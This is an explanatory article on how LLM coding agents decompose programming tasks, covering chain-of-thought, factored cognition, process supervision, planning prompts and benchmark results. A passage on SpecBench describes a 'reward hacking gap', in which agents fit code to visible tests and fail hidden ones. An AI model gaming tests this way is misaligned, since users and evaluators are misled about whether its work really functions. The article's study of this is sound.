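# Task decomposition for LLM coding agents: chain-of-thought, factored cognition and process supervision

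## What are chain-of-thought, factored cognition and process supervision, and how do they differ?

Task decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks, each with its own instruction and result, and combining those results into a result for the whole task. Programmers have long worked this way, writing a large program as many small functions. A language model that writes software can do the same because it was prompted to, because the software around it imposes the division, or because training rewarded it for doing so. People want decomposition because a model may make fewer mistakes on small parts than on one large problem, and because a person can inspect the parts when the whole is too big to follow. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave both reasons in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, though they added that a full account of the computation behind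 a model's answer remained an open question.

Chain-of-thought, factored cognition and process supervision are easy to confuse because all three involve steps. Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, in the same context. Factored cognition means splitting a task into self-contained subtasks and solving each one without access to the whole task. Process supervision means training or selecting a model by judging its intermediate steps, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final result. The first term describes what a model writes, the second describes the information each model call receives, and the third describes how the work is judged.

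### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that continues text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software translates the instructions, called the prompt, into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model produces new tokens one at a time, each dependent on the tokens before it, and the software translates them back into text. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time. It has a fixed maximum length, and both the prompt and the model's output count towards it. Text outside the window can affect the answer only if training left some trace of it in the model.

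A coding agent is a language model running in a loop in which it reads files, edits code, runs commands and sees the results. The software that keeps the loop going is called the harness, which *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) defines as everything in an agent except the model. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, follows one turn of the loop. The model outputs a request to run the tests with the command `pytest -q`, but nothing on the disk changes until the harness acts. If its rules allow the command, the harness starts it and the operating system executes it. The harness then adds the result, such as "2 failed, 14 passed", to the model's context and calls the model again. The slides also cite an experiment in which the company LangChain changed only the harness and raised the score on a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5.

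The harness also controls what goes into the context window. Every file the agent opens and every command result lengthens the prompt, and one user request can lead to hundreds of commands. When the prompt passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction. A harness can also start another agent, called a subagent, in a separate context, while the main agent keeps the whole task. As Raschka explains in *Components of A Coding Agent*, the main agent might hand over a side question, such as why a test is failing, so that one loop doesn't have to handle all the work. Factored cognition relies on software to create these separate contexts, because a model cannot leave out part of its own prompt.

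### How generated code gets a score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an attempt (the full record of reasoning and commands) from the outcome (the state of the files or database at the end). Coding benchmarks mostly score the outcome with tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives an agent reported problems from well-known Python projects and accepts a repair only if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still pass.

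"Pass rate" can mean the share of tests that a program passes or the share of tasks on which it passes every test, and the two can differ widely. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a finished program with its documentation and asked them to rebuild it from scratch. The median task had 770 tests. None of the nine models tested in May 2026 passed every test on any of the 200 tasks, and the best model passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Stronger models have come out since, but both figures are still worth reporting because a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. The same agent may also succeed on one run and fail on the next, which further complicates the pass rate. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding on all of three attempts.

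It also matters which tests the agent can run while it works. Visible tests help it find its mistakes, but it can also fit the program to them. Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, guard against that. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, wrote both kinds for 30 programming tasks. In their database task the visible tests try each type of query feature alone, and the hidden tests combine the features in single queries, as a real user would. They then compute the gap

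Δ = (pass rate on visible tests) − (pass rate on hidden tests).

Agents almost always scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues call this gap, Δ, the "reward hacking gap", where reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The name slightly overstates what the gap shows. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. This seems right, since an honest mistake in how two features interact would leave the same gap.

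### The order-report example

A small program is enough to show how the three ideas differ. Suppose a shop owner wants a command-line tool, a program that runs from a typed command, which reads a file of orders, validates it and reports revenue by month. Each line of the file holds an order number, a date and an amount. The owner mentions in the request that refunds appear as negative amounts. A natural design has four functions:

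- `read_orders` turns the lines of the file into order records.
- `check_order` decides whether a record is valid.
- `revenue_by_month` adds up the amounts for each month.
- `main` calls the other functions and prints the report.

Someone who writes `check_order` without having read the owner's remark might reasonably reject refunds as typing errors, because their amounts are negative. If March has orders of 100 and 50 and a refund of 30, the right total is 120, but this tool would print 150. Visible tests that give `check_order` an ordinary order and one dated 31 February would pass, as would a test that gives `revenue_by_month` a short list to add up. A hidden test that runs the whole tool on a file with a refund would fail. Programmers call this difficulty coupling, the degree to which one part of a program depends on decisions made in another.

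Having a model build this tool in steps requires choosing where to split the task, what information each step gets, and what to reward.

### Where to split the task

Without decomposition, the model reads the request and outputs the program straight away. With chain-of-thought, it first writes some reasoning, then the code, in the same output. For the order tool, it might write that a valid row needs a real date and a number, that the check must allow negative numbers because refunds are negative, and that the totals need the year as well as the month. This reasoning can affect the code because each token the model generates depends on the text before it.

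Wei and colleagues got models to produce a chain-of-thought by including a few worked examples in the prompt, eight for most of their arithmetic problems. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, they had the model write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens but no words. In another variant, the model wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as asking for the answer directly. These tests used maths word problems and models from 2022, so the result is weak evidence of how much a current coding agent gains. It supports the basic account that intermediate steps help because they are in the context before the answer. Reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain-of-thought without being asked, work on the same principle.

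A chain-of-thought splits the task loosely, wherever the model starts a new thought. Other splits are more explicit. Codex has a built-in tool that lets the model write and update a plan, and a plan for the order tool might list the four functions as separate items. A human designer can also fix the four functions in advance and leave the model only their contents. In its essay on supervising process, the non-profit Ought writes that the designer of a system can divide the task, or the system can divide it as it goes, as one more subtask.

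### What each step can see

In a chain-of-thought, the model writes each step with everything before it in context. When it reaches `check_order`, the context still contains the owner's remark about refunds, whatever the model has written about it, and any early mistakes.

Factored cognition gives that up on purpose. Ought proposed the idea in 2018 with people in the place of models, each working on one question in an isolated workspace. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, turned it into a procedure for language models, which they call factored decomposition. It has three stages:

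1. In the decomposition stage, the model receives the original question and writes a list of subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
2. In the answering stage, the harness sends each subquestion that does not depend on another to the model in a fresh context. The model then revises the list, putting the new answers in place of the references, and the procedure repeats until it has what it needs.
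3. In the recomposition stage, the model receives the original question again, together with all the subquestions and answers, and gives a final answer.

For the order tool, the first call would read the owner's request and write a specification for each function. A second call would receive only something like "given a list of valid orders, each with a date and an amount, return the total for each month", and would write `revenue_by_month`. Its context would not mention the file, the shop or the report. Another call would write `check_order` from its own specification. If that specification required only a real date and an amount, and left out refunds, the call's context would contain nothing to correct the omission. The first call therefore has to foresee every fact that each part will need.

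People often mislabel a third arrangement, which lies between these two, as factored cognition. The model writes a subquestion, answers it, writes and answers the next one, and finally answers the original question, all in one continuous output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this chain-of-thought decomposition. For the order tool, the model might ask which rows are invalid and answer that they are those without a real date or a number, then ask whether an amount can be negative and answer that it can, for refunds. The output looks like a record of factored cognition, but the model answered the first question with the owner's whole request in view, and the second with the first answer in view as well. To tell which method produced the text, one has to check whether the input to the model call that answered each subquestion contained the original request. By that test, a coding agent that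 writes itself a four-item plan and then works through it in one session is using chain-of-thought. The distinction matters in practice because Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the two arrangements differ both in accuracy and in how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

Subagents also fall somewhere in between, but for a different reason. A subagent has its own context, but Raschka points out that it is useful only if it inherits enough context to do real work. It can usually open files too, so a subagent told to write `check_order` might find a note about refunds in the project folder and get the function right. The amount of context available to a step is a matter of degree, ranging from a bare specification to one shared context.

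### What to reward

Everything so far requires only prompts and harness code. The last choice arises in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Under outcome supervision, the score for the order tool would depend only on whether the finished program passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training of this kind for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For programming problems, the developers ran the code against a fixed set of test cases. They also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but the score did not depend on the quality of that reasoning. Even so, the average length of the model's responses grew during training.

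Process supervision gives a model feedback on the steps of its reasoning, not just on its final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference most clearly because every model used the same format, writing lines of reasoning that ended in a number. The feedback concerned either the number alone or the lines that led to it. The paper also reports how often a right answer rested on at least one wrong line, an error that a check of the final answer always misses.

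Process supervision can be used without changing the model that does the work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled 800,000 steps of model-written maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A second model, the process reward model, was trained on these labels to estimate the probability that a given step is correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so a single doubtful step lowered it. The researchers used the scores to choose the best of many solutions, but not to train the model that wrote them.

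In maths a step is usually a line of working. Code has no such obvious unit. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, note that earlier work often took each line of code as a step, which can mean hundreds of steps for one program, and they take each function instead. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, make the same choice and label each function by running tests written for it alone. They first place the function in a reference program whose other functions are known to work, so that it gets no blame for faults elsewhere. The finished program also gets a label of its own. If the order tool's only fault is a `check_order` that fails its own test for refunds, the labels come out as

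| | `read_orders` | `check_order` | `revenue_by_month` | `main` | whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Outcome supervision uses only the last column, so it would discourage all four functions equally. Training that uses the other columns can discourage the faulty function and reinforce the three good ones.

Tests of the whole program and tests of its functions can also disagree. If the tests for the whole program never include a refund, the tool passes even though `check_order` is broken. Nechnech and colleagues found 1,194 conflicts of this sort in one training set of 11,397 programs. Conversely, every function can pass its own tests while the program fails, as would happen if whoever wrote the tests for `check_order` also hadn't heard about refunds. Judging steps therefore moves the coupling problem into the tests for each step rather than solving it.

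The line between process and outcome supervision is not sharp. A test of `check_order` checks the outcome of writing that function, but only one step of writing the larger program. Step scores can also come entirely from final results. The usual method, which Zhang and colleagues start from and then try to correct for noise, is to have a model complete an unfinished program several times and record the share of completions that are correct. If one completion in eight works once the bad `check_order` is in place, the unfinished program scores 0.125. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model marks every step and then predicts the final result, and its reward depends only on that prediction. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes the type of reward model from the type of data used to train it. Because a process reward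 model's labels can come from final results, it is worth checking their source when someone reports using one.

### How the choices combine

The table lists some of the combinations the sources describe. In the first three rows, the split and the view of the task are the same, and only the reward differs.

| Arrangement | Where the task splits | What each step can see | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
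| Chain-of-thought from a prompt | In the model's text, as it writes | Everything so far | Nothing (no training) |
| Chain-of-thought trained on outcomes | In the model's text, as it writes | Everything so far | The final result, such as passed tests |
| Chain-of-thought with process supervision | In the model's text, line by line | Everything so far | Each line of reasoning |
| Subquestions and answers in one context | At explicit subquestions | Everything so far | Nothing (no training) |
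| Factored decomposition | At explicit subquestions | Its own subquestion, with any earlier answers written into it | Nothing (no training) |
| Function-level supervision | At the functions of the program | Everything so far | Each function and the whole program |
| Separately trained components | At stages that a designer has fixed | The input to its own stage | The work of each stage |

The last row comes from Ought, which describes a question-answering system where one model writes search queries, another extracts passages and a third summarises them, each trained separately. It is the only row with both separate contexts and process supervision, which may explain why people conflate the two. Ought sees breaking a long task into short, meaningful ones as the basic problem in building a system that people can supervise by its process. But separate contexts and process supervision don't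 require each other. The same three models could learn from ratings of the final answer alone, and a process reward model can score a chain-of-thought written in a single context.

The three choices are independent, except that the second and third require some kind of split, since without one there are no steps to isolate or reward. The split used for judging can still differ from the one used for writing. For example, a model can write the order tool in one go, and a grader can divide it into functions afterwards.

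A single coding agent may mix several rows. Its model may have learned chain-of-thought through outcome supervision, and its harness may send `check_order` to a subagent with a fresh context, all without anyone having scored an intermediate step. If that agent wrongly reports 150 for March, the error has several possible causes. The main agent's reasoning may have overlooked the refunds, in which case a better prompt or a better model could help. The reasoning may instead have been fine, but the instruction to the subagent omitted the refunds, so the fault was in the information the subagent received. Or the model may have learned, from many programs whose tests contained no refunds, that a check which rejects negative amounts is usually good enough.

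## How can a prompt make a model break a programming problem into steps?

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change its prompt, and most early work on decomposition did only that. The methods range from adding one sentence to writing a program that calls the model hundreds of times. Most of them date from 2022 to 2024, when a model usually answered immediately unless the prompt asked for reasoning. Current models mostly reason first without being asked, so only newer tests can show how much of the early gains remains.

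### From one sentence to a tree search

Wei and colleagues' original form of chain-of-thought prompting puts worked examples in the prompt. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reprints one about a grove that has 15 trees before workers plant more and 21 afterwards. The problem is to find how many they planted. The sample solution goes through both numbers, subtracts, and then gives the answer, 6. The method takes one model call, and the person writing the prompt does not specify the steps for the new problem. A shorter version drops the examples and appends the sentence "Let's think step by step".

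A plan-and-solve prompt instructs the model to write a plan for the whole problem and then carry it out. For the order tool, the output might open with "read the file, check each order, add up the months, print the report" and continue with the code. The plan and the code still come from a single call, and nothing forces the model to follow its plan.

Least-to-most prompting uses two prompts and ordinary software to connect them. The splitting prompt shows how to turn a problem into a list of easier ones, and the solving prompt shows how to solve them in order. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) explains the method with SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions. The command "look around right thrice and walk twice" yields the subproblems "look right", "look around right", "look around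 right thrice" and "walk twice". The model translates "look right", the software appends the answer to the prompt, and the model then translates "look around right". These steps repeat until the model has translated the full command. With only 14 examples in the prompt, the method got 99.7% of SCAN right.

SCAN suits the method unusually well because "walk twice" means the same thing wherever it occurs. Drozdov and colleagues then had the model translate English questions into database queries, where the same phrase could need different translations in different questions. They had to give the model more of the context around each subproblem. This is the same coupling problem as in `check_order`, where what counts as valid depends on the owner's remark about refunds.

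Decomposed prompting goes further and gives each kind of subtask its own prompt. A decomposer prompt contains examples of how to break up a task. Each kind of subtask has a handler, usually another prompt with its own examples, but sometimes an ordinary function or a search engine. A small program called the controller passes text between them. In an example from Khot and colleagues, the task is to join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan" with a space:

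1. The decomposer writes a subquestion (what are the words in "Jack Ryan"?) and names the handler `split`.
2. The controller sends the subquestion to `split` and adds the answer, a list of two words, to the decomposer's context.
3. The decomposer asks the handler `str_pos` for the first letter of each word. The controller calls it once per word and gets "J" and "R".
4. The decomposer asks the handler `merge` to join the letters, which gives "J R".
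5. The decomposer writes an end marker, and the controller returns the last answer.

Each handler receives only its own examples and subquestion, so this is factored cognition. But in least-to-most prompting, each subproblem is given together with all the earlier ones and their answers.

As a control, Khot and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the same letter-picking procedure written out as one long chain-of-thought, and the separate prompts still did better. As the lists of words grew, decomposed prompting stayed close to 100% accuracy while chain-of-thought became less accurate. They didn't test it on writing programs, and picking letters out of words is a task whose parts barely depend on each other. Some of their other gains came from extracting answers more reliably. On one set of arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 95% when a second model call read the final answer out of the reasoning,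 because the usual text pattern had missed many answers.

The methods so far follow a single line of reasoning. Tree-of-thought prompting, summarised in *HumanEval on Latest GPT Models* (2024), has the model write several possible next thoughts and treats each as a branch. Software then explores the tree breadth-first, covering each level before the next, or depth-first, following one branch to its end before backing up. The search needs a way to tell promising branches from dead ends, which is hard for programs because half a program often won't run, and a wrong decision about refunds looks fine until someone tests it. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), Wang, Cassano and colleagues point out that earlier searches of this kind had mostly been shown to work on somewhat contrived puzzles, where the steps are fairly obvious.

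### Planning prompts for code

Self-planning code generation is the plainest of the methods made for programming. The prompt shows a few tasks with short plans, the model writes a plan for the new task, and then it writes the code. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, put the general scheme in symbols. If x is the task, p the plan, c the code and M the model, then

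p ~ M(p | x), followed by c ~ M(c | x, p).

Both steps include x, so the refunds are still in the input to the coding step even if the plan leaves them out. The paper's experiments prompt the model for a short numbered plan that keeps the edge cases, describes the data and control flow in order, and contains no code.

Structured chain-of-thought restricts the form of the reasoning to the building blocks of ordinary programs: sequence, branch and loop. For the middle of the order tool, the model might write

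```
Input: a list of orders. Output: a total for each month.
for each order:
    if the date is not real or the amount is not a number:
        skip the order
    else:
        add the amount to the total for its year and month
```

This is nearly code. The format pushes the model to specify what happens in each branch, which a looser plan such as "validate the orders" leaves open.

Other prompts are designed to produce modular programs. According to the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), Modularization-of-Thought arranges the reasoning as a graph of smaller independent steps, and CodeChain has the model revise its program several times, reusing promising modules from earlier attempts.

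*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these prompts on six models and six sets of Python problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from the period when most of the methods appeared, solved 46.5% of problems on average with a direct prompt, 55.2% with self-planning and 55.1% with structured chain-of-thought. However, GPT-5-Mini, a much stronger model, wrote the plans for every model, so these gains don't show how well GPT-3.5-Turbo would do with its own plans. When a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the structured reasoning instead, the results were worse, and poor reasoning was sometimes worse than no reasoning.

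The prompt "Let's think step by step" is a fairer test of what a model can do with its own reasoning, and it lowered the average over the six models from 54.1% to 52.0%. Jin and colleagues blame spurious logic in the reasoning, but that may not be the whole explanation. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-Coder-480B both fell from 31.76% to 14.19%. Identical drops in models of such different sizes look more like a problem with extracting or formatting the code than equally bad reasoning.

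### Parsel, worked through on the order tool

Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Parsel*, took the assembly of the program away from the model. Parsel is a small language in which a line describes a function in ordinary words, indentation shows which function relies on which, and optional lines give an input with its expected output. In roughly this notation, the order tool could look like this:

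```
main(lines): return the revenue for each month in an order file
["1,2026-03-02,100", "2,2026-03-05,50", "3,2026-03-09,-30"] -> {"2026-03": 120}
  read_orders(lines): turn each line into a number, a date and an amount
  check_order(order): return True if the order is valid
  revenue_by_month(orders): add up the amounts for each month
```

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A model writes a plan in ordinary language and translates it into Parsel.
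2. For each function, a code model writes several versions, say eight. When it writes `main`, its prompt includes the descriptions of the other three functions as if someone had already written them, so `main` can call them whatever their code turns out to be.
3. Ordinary software combines the versions into complete programs and runs the tests until a combination passes.

Eight versions of each of four functions take about as much text as eight complete programs, but they combine into 8⁴ = 4,096 programs to test. Suppose six of the eight versions of `check_order` reject negative amounts. Any program that includes one of them returns 150 for March and fails, so the search selects one of the other two. The vague description "return True if the order is valid" does no harm here, because the test of the whole tool contains a refund. Without the refund, the search would accept the six bad versions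 as readily as the two good ones. If every function had good tests of its own, the software could instead choose a version of each function one at a time, with at most 32 checks.

Recombining functions from different versions raises the chance of getting a correct program. Suppose each version of each of the four functions is right half the time, independently of the rest. A complete program is then right with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, and the chance that at least one of eight complete programs is right is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40%. With recombination, each function needs only one correct version among its eight, which happens for all four functions with probability (1 − (1/2)⁸)⁴, or about 98%. Real mistakes aren't independent, though. If the plan misreads the owner's request, all eight versions may share the error.

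Parsel with OpenAI's early code model Codex solved 25.5% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, while the best earlier result from sampling complete programs was 14.5%. The gain seems to come from the descriptions, the recombination and the tests, not from the plan in words. When Zelikman and colleagues had Codex turn the same plans straight into Python, with the same number of samples, it solved only 6% of a random 100 problems. How the problems were split also mattered. One of the researchers, an experienced competitive programmer, wrote Parsel by hand for ten problems and solved five, compared with two when GPT-3 did the splitting.

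### PlanSearch and the search for a different idea

Wang, Cassano and colleagues observed that when a model makes many attempts at a problem, the programs often differ only in details and share the same wrong idea. In one experiment, they had GPT-4o-mini write five solution ideas for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs for each idea. The share of working programs for a given idea tended towards either 0% or 100%, so most of the variation came from the idea rather than from turning it into code.

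Their method, PlanSearch, therefore searches over ideas:

1. The model lists observations about the problem, typically three to six.
2. Software forms every subset of at most two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 subsets.
3. For each subset, the model derives new observations from the ones in it, and the software forms subsets again.
4. For each of these, the model writes a solution in words. A further prompt supposes that the solution is wrong and asks for criticism, which leads to a second solution.
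5. The model translates each solution into pseudocode and then into Python.

This usually gives 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations are wrong, but the method still works because they are only meant to push the model towards different ideas. It would help little with the order tool, where the model has to remember a remark about refunds rather than discover a clever algorithm.

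The main results use pass@200, the share of problems on which at least one of 200 programs passes all the tests. On LiveCodeBench, a regularly refreshed set of competition problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% with one direct attempt, 55.6% with 200 direct attempts and 77.0% with 200 PlanSearch attempts. But PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single attempt, since more varied ideas include more bad ones, so a user who wants one program needs a way to pick out a good one. The few example tests that come with each problem help a lot. After discarding programs that failed them, PlanSearch reached 77.1% with 20 submissions instead of 200.

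### How much of the gain is extra computation?

A method that writes plans, drafts and hundreds of programs uses far more computation than one direct answer, and a model that just tries again will also solve more problems. A fair comparison therefore gives the direct method the same amount of computation. In Parsel's best-known result, Zelikman and colleagues report a rise from 67% to 85% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The 67% was the best earlier score for a single attempt. When GPT-4 wrote 32 complete programs per problem and the same automatically generated tests chose among them, it reached 81.1%. Parsel reached 85.1% with a similar number of samples. Decomposition therefore accounts for about 4 of the 18 points, and the other 14 are the difference between the earlier single-attempt score and GPT-4's score with 32 programs.

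The table lists the main results for methods made for code and what each baseline was allowed to do. The self-planning and structured chain-of-thought figures come from Jin and colleagues and are averages over six benchmarks.

| Method | Benchmark | Model | Baseline | Baseline score | Score with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-planning | Six Python sets | GPT-3.5-Turbo | One direct attempt | 46.5% | 55.2% |
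| Self-planning | Six Python sets | GPT-5 | One direct attempt | 59.8% | 61.1% |
| Structured chain-of-thought | Six Python sets | GPT-3.5-Turbo | One direct attempt | 46.5% | 55.1% |
| Structured chain-of-thought | Six Python sets | GPT-5 | One direct attempt | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| Parsel | APPS, competition level | Codex | Best earlier result from direct sampling | 14.5% | 25.5% |
| Parsel | HumanEval | GPT-4 | 32 direct samples, same tests | 81.1% | 85.1% |
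| PlanSearch | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 direct attempts | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| PlanSearch | LiveCodeBench | o1-mini | 200 direct attempts | 90.8% | 91.3% |

The PlanSearch study is better controlled than Jin and colleagues'. Comparing equal numbers of attempts gives PlanSearch an advantage, because it also uses tokens on observations and plans for each program. Wang, Cassano and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal computation, and PlanSearch still performed better once the budget was large enough. Jin and colleagues count tokens but don't give the direct prompt extra attempts, so their averages don't show whether an improvement comes from a good plan or from more computation.

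Extra calls can also help by testing and repairing code rather than by planning it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, tested AgentCoder, in which one agent writes code, another writes tests, and a third runs them and reports back. It raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval from 90.4% with a plain request to 96.3%. Without the test results and the rounds of repair, the same arrangement scored 87.8%. At least in this case, the gain came from running the code, not from dividing the roles.

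In Jin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 solves 95.7% of HumanEval with a direct prompt, so a gain as large as Parsel's is no longer possible there. In 2024, Wang, Cassano and colleagues found that small models already scored close to the maximum on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short problems with extra tests. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems, so its 2024 scores are not comparable with later ones.

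### When models began to plan unprompted

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reason without being prompted to, which removes much of the need for these prompts. In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues found that a chain-of-thought prompt raised o1-mini's score on HumanEval from 93.9% to 94.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o wrote the chain-of-thought because OpenAI's restrictions prevented them from asking o1-mini to write one out. HumanEval left little room for improvement, but the pattern was similar on harder problems, where 200 attempts with PlanSearch scored half a point higher than 200 without it.

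Working through a hard problem in steps still helped, but o1-mini no longer needed a prompt to do it. On problems where its displayed reasoning had at least five steps, o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 16.7%, compared with 2.9% on problems with fewer steps.

More recent tests have had mixed results. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, added a plan-and-solve instruction to the prompts of seven reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent gain in accuracy across six benchmark settings. The best evidence for explicit plans comes from Jin and colleagues' tests of GPT-5, which reasons by default. On MHPP, a set of 210 fairly hard Python problems, plans from GPT-5-Mini raised its score from 57.1% to 68.1%, or 23 more problems. The planner was the smaller model this time, so GPT-5 was not just copying a stronger model's solution.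 But on a version of HumanEval in 12 programming languages, similar plans lowered GPT-5's average from 85.5% to 83.5%. A plan may help when a problem leaves a lot to work out but interfere when the model would have solved it anyway.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) switched off models' built-in reasoning to see whether a written plan could take its place. Fourteen models wrote code both directly and from their own plans on two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and Code2Bench, which draws its tasks from recent real code. The plans helped in only 11 of the 28 comparisons, all involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol or Alibaba's Qwen models. The Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek models did worse with their own plans every time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, fell from 65.1% to 56.6% on LiveCodeBench. The study ran direct coding once but averaged three runs for planning, so the small differences mean little. Still,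 the results are poor support for the idea that planning first is good practice in general.

Plans from a better planner, however, could raise scores substantially. With plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 53.7% to 72.2% on LiveCodeBench, and the small Qwen3-4B roughly doubled its score, from 24.6% to 50.1%. Weaker plans could lower scores. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 58.3% to 50.9% when it followed plans from its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B. These figures suggest that a plan's usefulness depends on the quality of the thinking behind it. The study has no repeated-sampling control, so it doesn't show that splitting the work beats spending the same computation on direct attempts. It also tested single problems, and the models couldn't run code or revise the plan, so the setup differs from a coding agent's work.

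### Where reasoning wastes tokens

With reasoning models, the practical question is now how many steps to generate rather than how to ask for them. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-32B five times with reasoning on and five times with it off. Reasoning raised the average score from 71.1% to 76.5% on HumanEval Pro, where each solution must build on the solution to a simpler problem. On BugsInPy, a set of real bugs from Python projects, it raised the repair rate from 3.5% to 7.9%. On MBPP Pro, which has mostly easier problems of the HumanEval Pro type, the change from 68.1% to 69.5% was not statistically significant, although the model used a median of more than 2,000 reasoning tokens per task.

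In one example, a model wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before giving a correct 12-line function that returns the two closest numbers in a list. The complete function had already appeared in the reasoning, 211 tokens before the end. To find out how much of such reasoning is necessary, Huang and colleagues cut stored traces short and had Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning turned off, write the program from what was left. It did not do significantly worse with half the trace than with the full trace. Stopping the trace as soon as solution code appeared was less reliable, helping some models and hurting others.

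Small models sometimes use up their tokens on reasoning and never write a program. Twist and colleagues gave each model 32,000 tokens per problem, and OpenReason-7B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, failed this way on 27.7% of even the simple function-writing tasks. In 94% of such failures across all the models, the reasoning had fallen into a repeating loop. Larger Qwen models rarely had this problem, and on competition problems their gains from reasoning clearly justified the extra tokens. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests.

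Asking for less reasoning was as unpredictable as asking for more. A prompt to consider only key points, such as inputs and edge cases, cut Qwen3-8B's overruns from 21.4% to 3.6% at similar accuracy. The same prompt, and another that asked for brevity, lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points. Inserting the marker that ends reasoning after a set number of tokens worked more reliably. With a suitable limit, CodeReason-7B, a sibling of OpenReason-7B trained for code, gained almost 20 points on average. The right limit varied with the model and the task, and OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning at all.

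## Can programming be split into parts that are solved without seeing the whole?

Most of the prompts described so far keep the original problem in the model's context while it works through the steps. In factored cognition, whoever solves a part doesn't see the whole problem. If programming could be done this way, the parts could be solved in parallel, each could fit in a small context window, and a person could check them one at a time. Researchers have tested whether programming can be split like this, first with human volunteers and later with models.

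### The factored cognition hypothesis

In its *Factored Cognition* project, Ought set out in 2018 to learn whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". The hypothesis is that recursive decomposition can turn a complex thinking task into self-contained subtasks, each easier than the original and understandable to a person. The decomposition is recursive because whoever receives a subtask may split it again.

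A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing anything about the wider task. Part of a hard physics problem would qualify only if the solver didn't need to know that the problem was about physics. In the order tool, writing `revenue_by_month` from its specification is self-contained, but "Find out why the March figure is wrong" is not, because the solver needs to know what the figure should be and what each function assumes about the others. Ordinary teamwork doesn't meet the definition, since a programmer who writes one module usually knows what the product is for.

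The idea comes from iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Ought explains it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. You could answer more than you could alone, and still more if each copy had 100 assistants of its own. In the AI version, a model learns to imitate the answers of the whole group, copies of that model become the new assistants, and the process repeats. Because each contribution is short, people can check it and record examples of it for training. The combined system could be much more capable than any of its parts, but only if difficult work can be divided into such short tasks. If dividing the work sacrifices too much capability, developers will have a strong incentive to train powerful systems in some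 other way.

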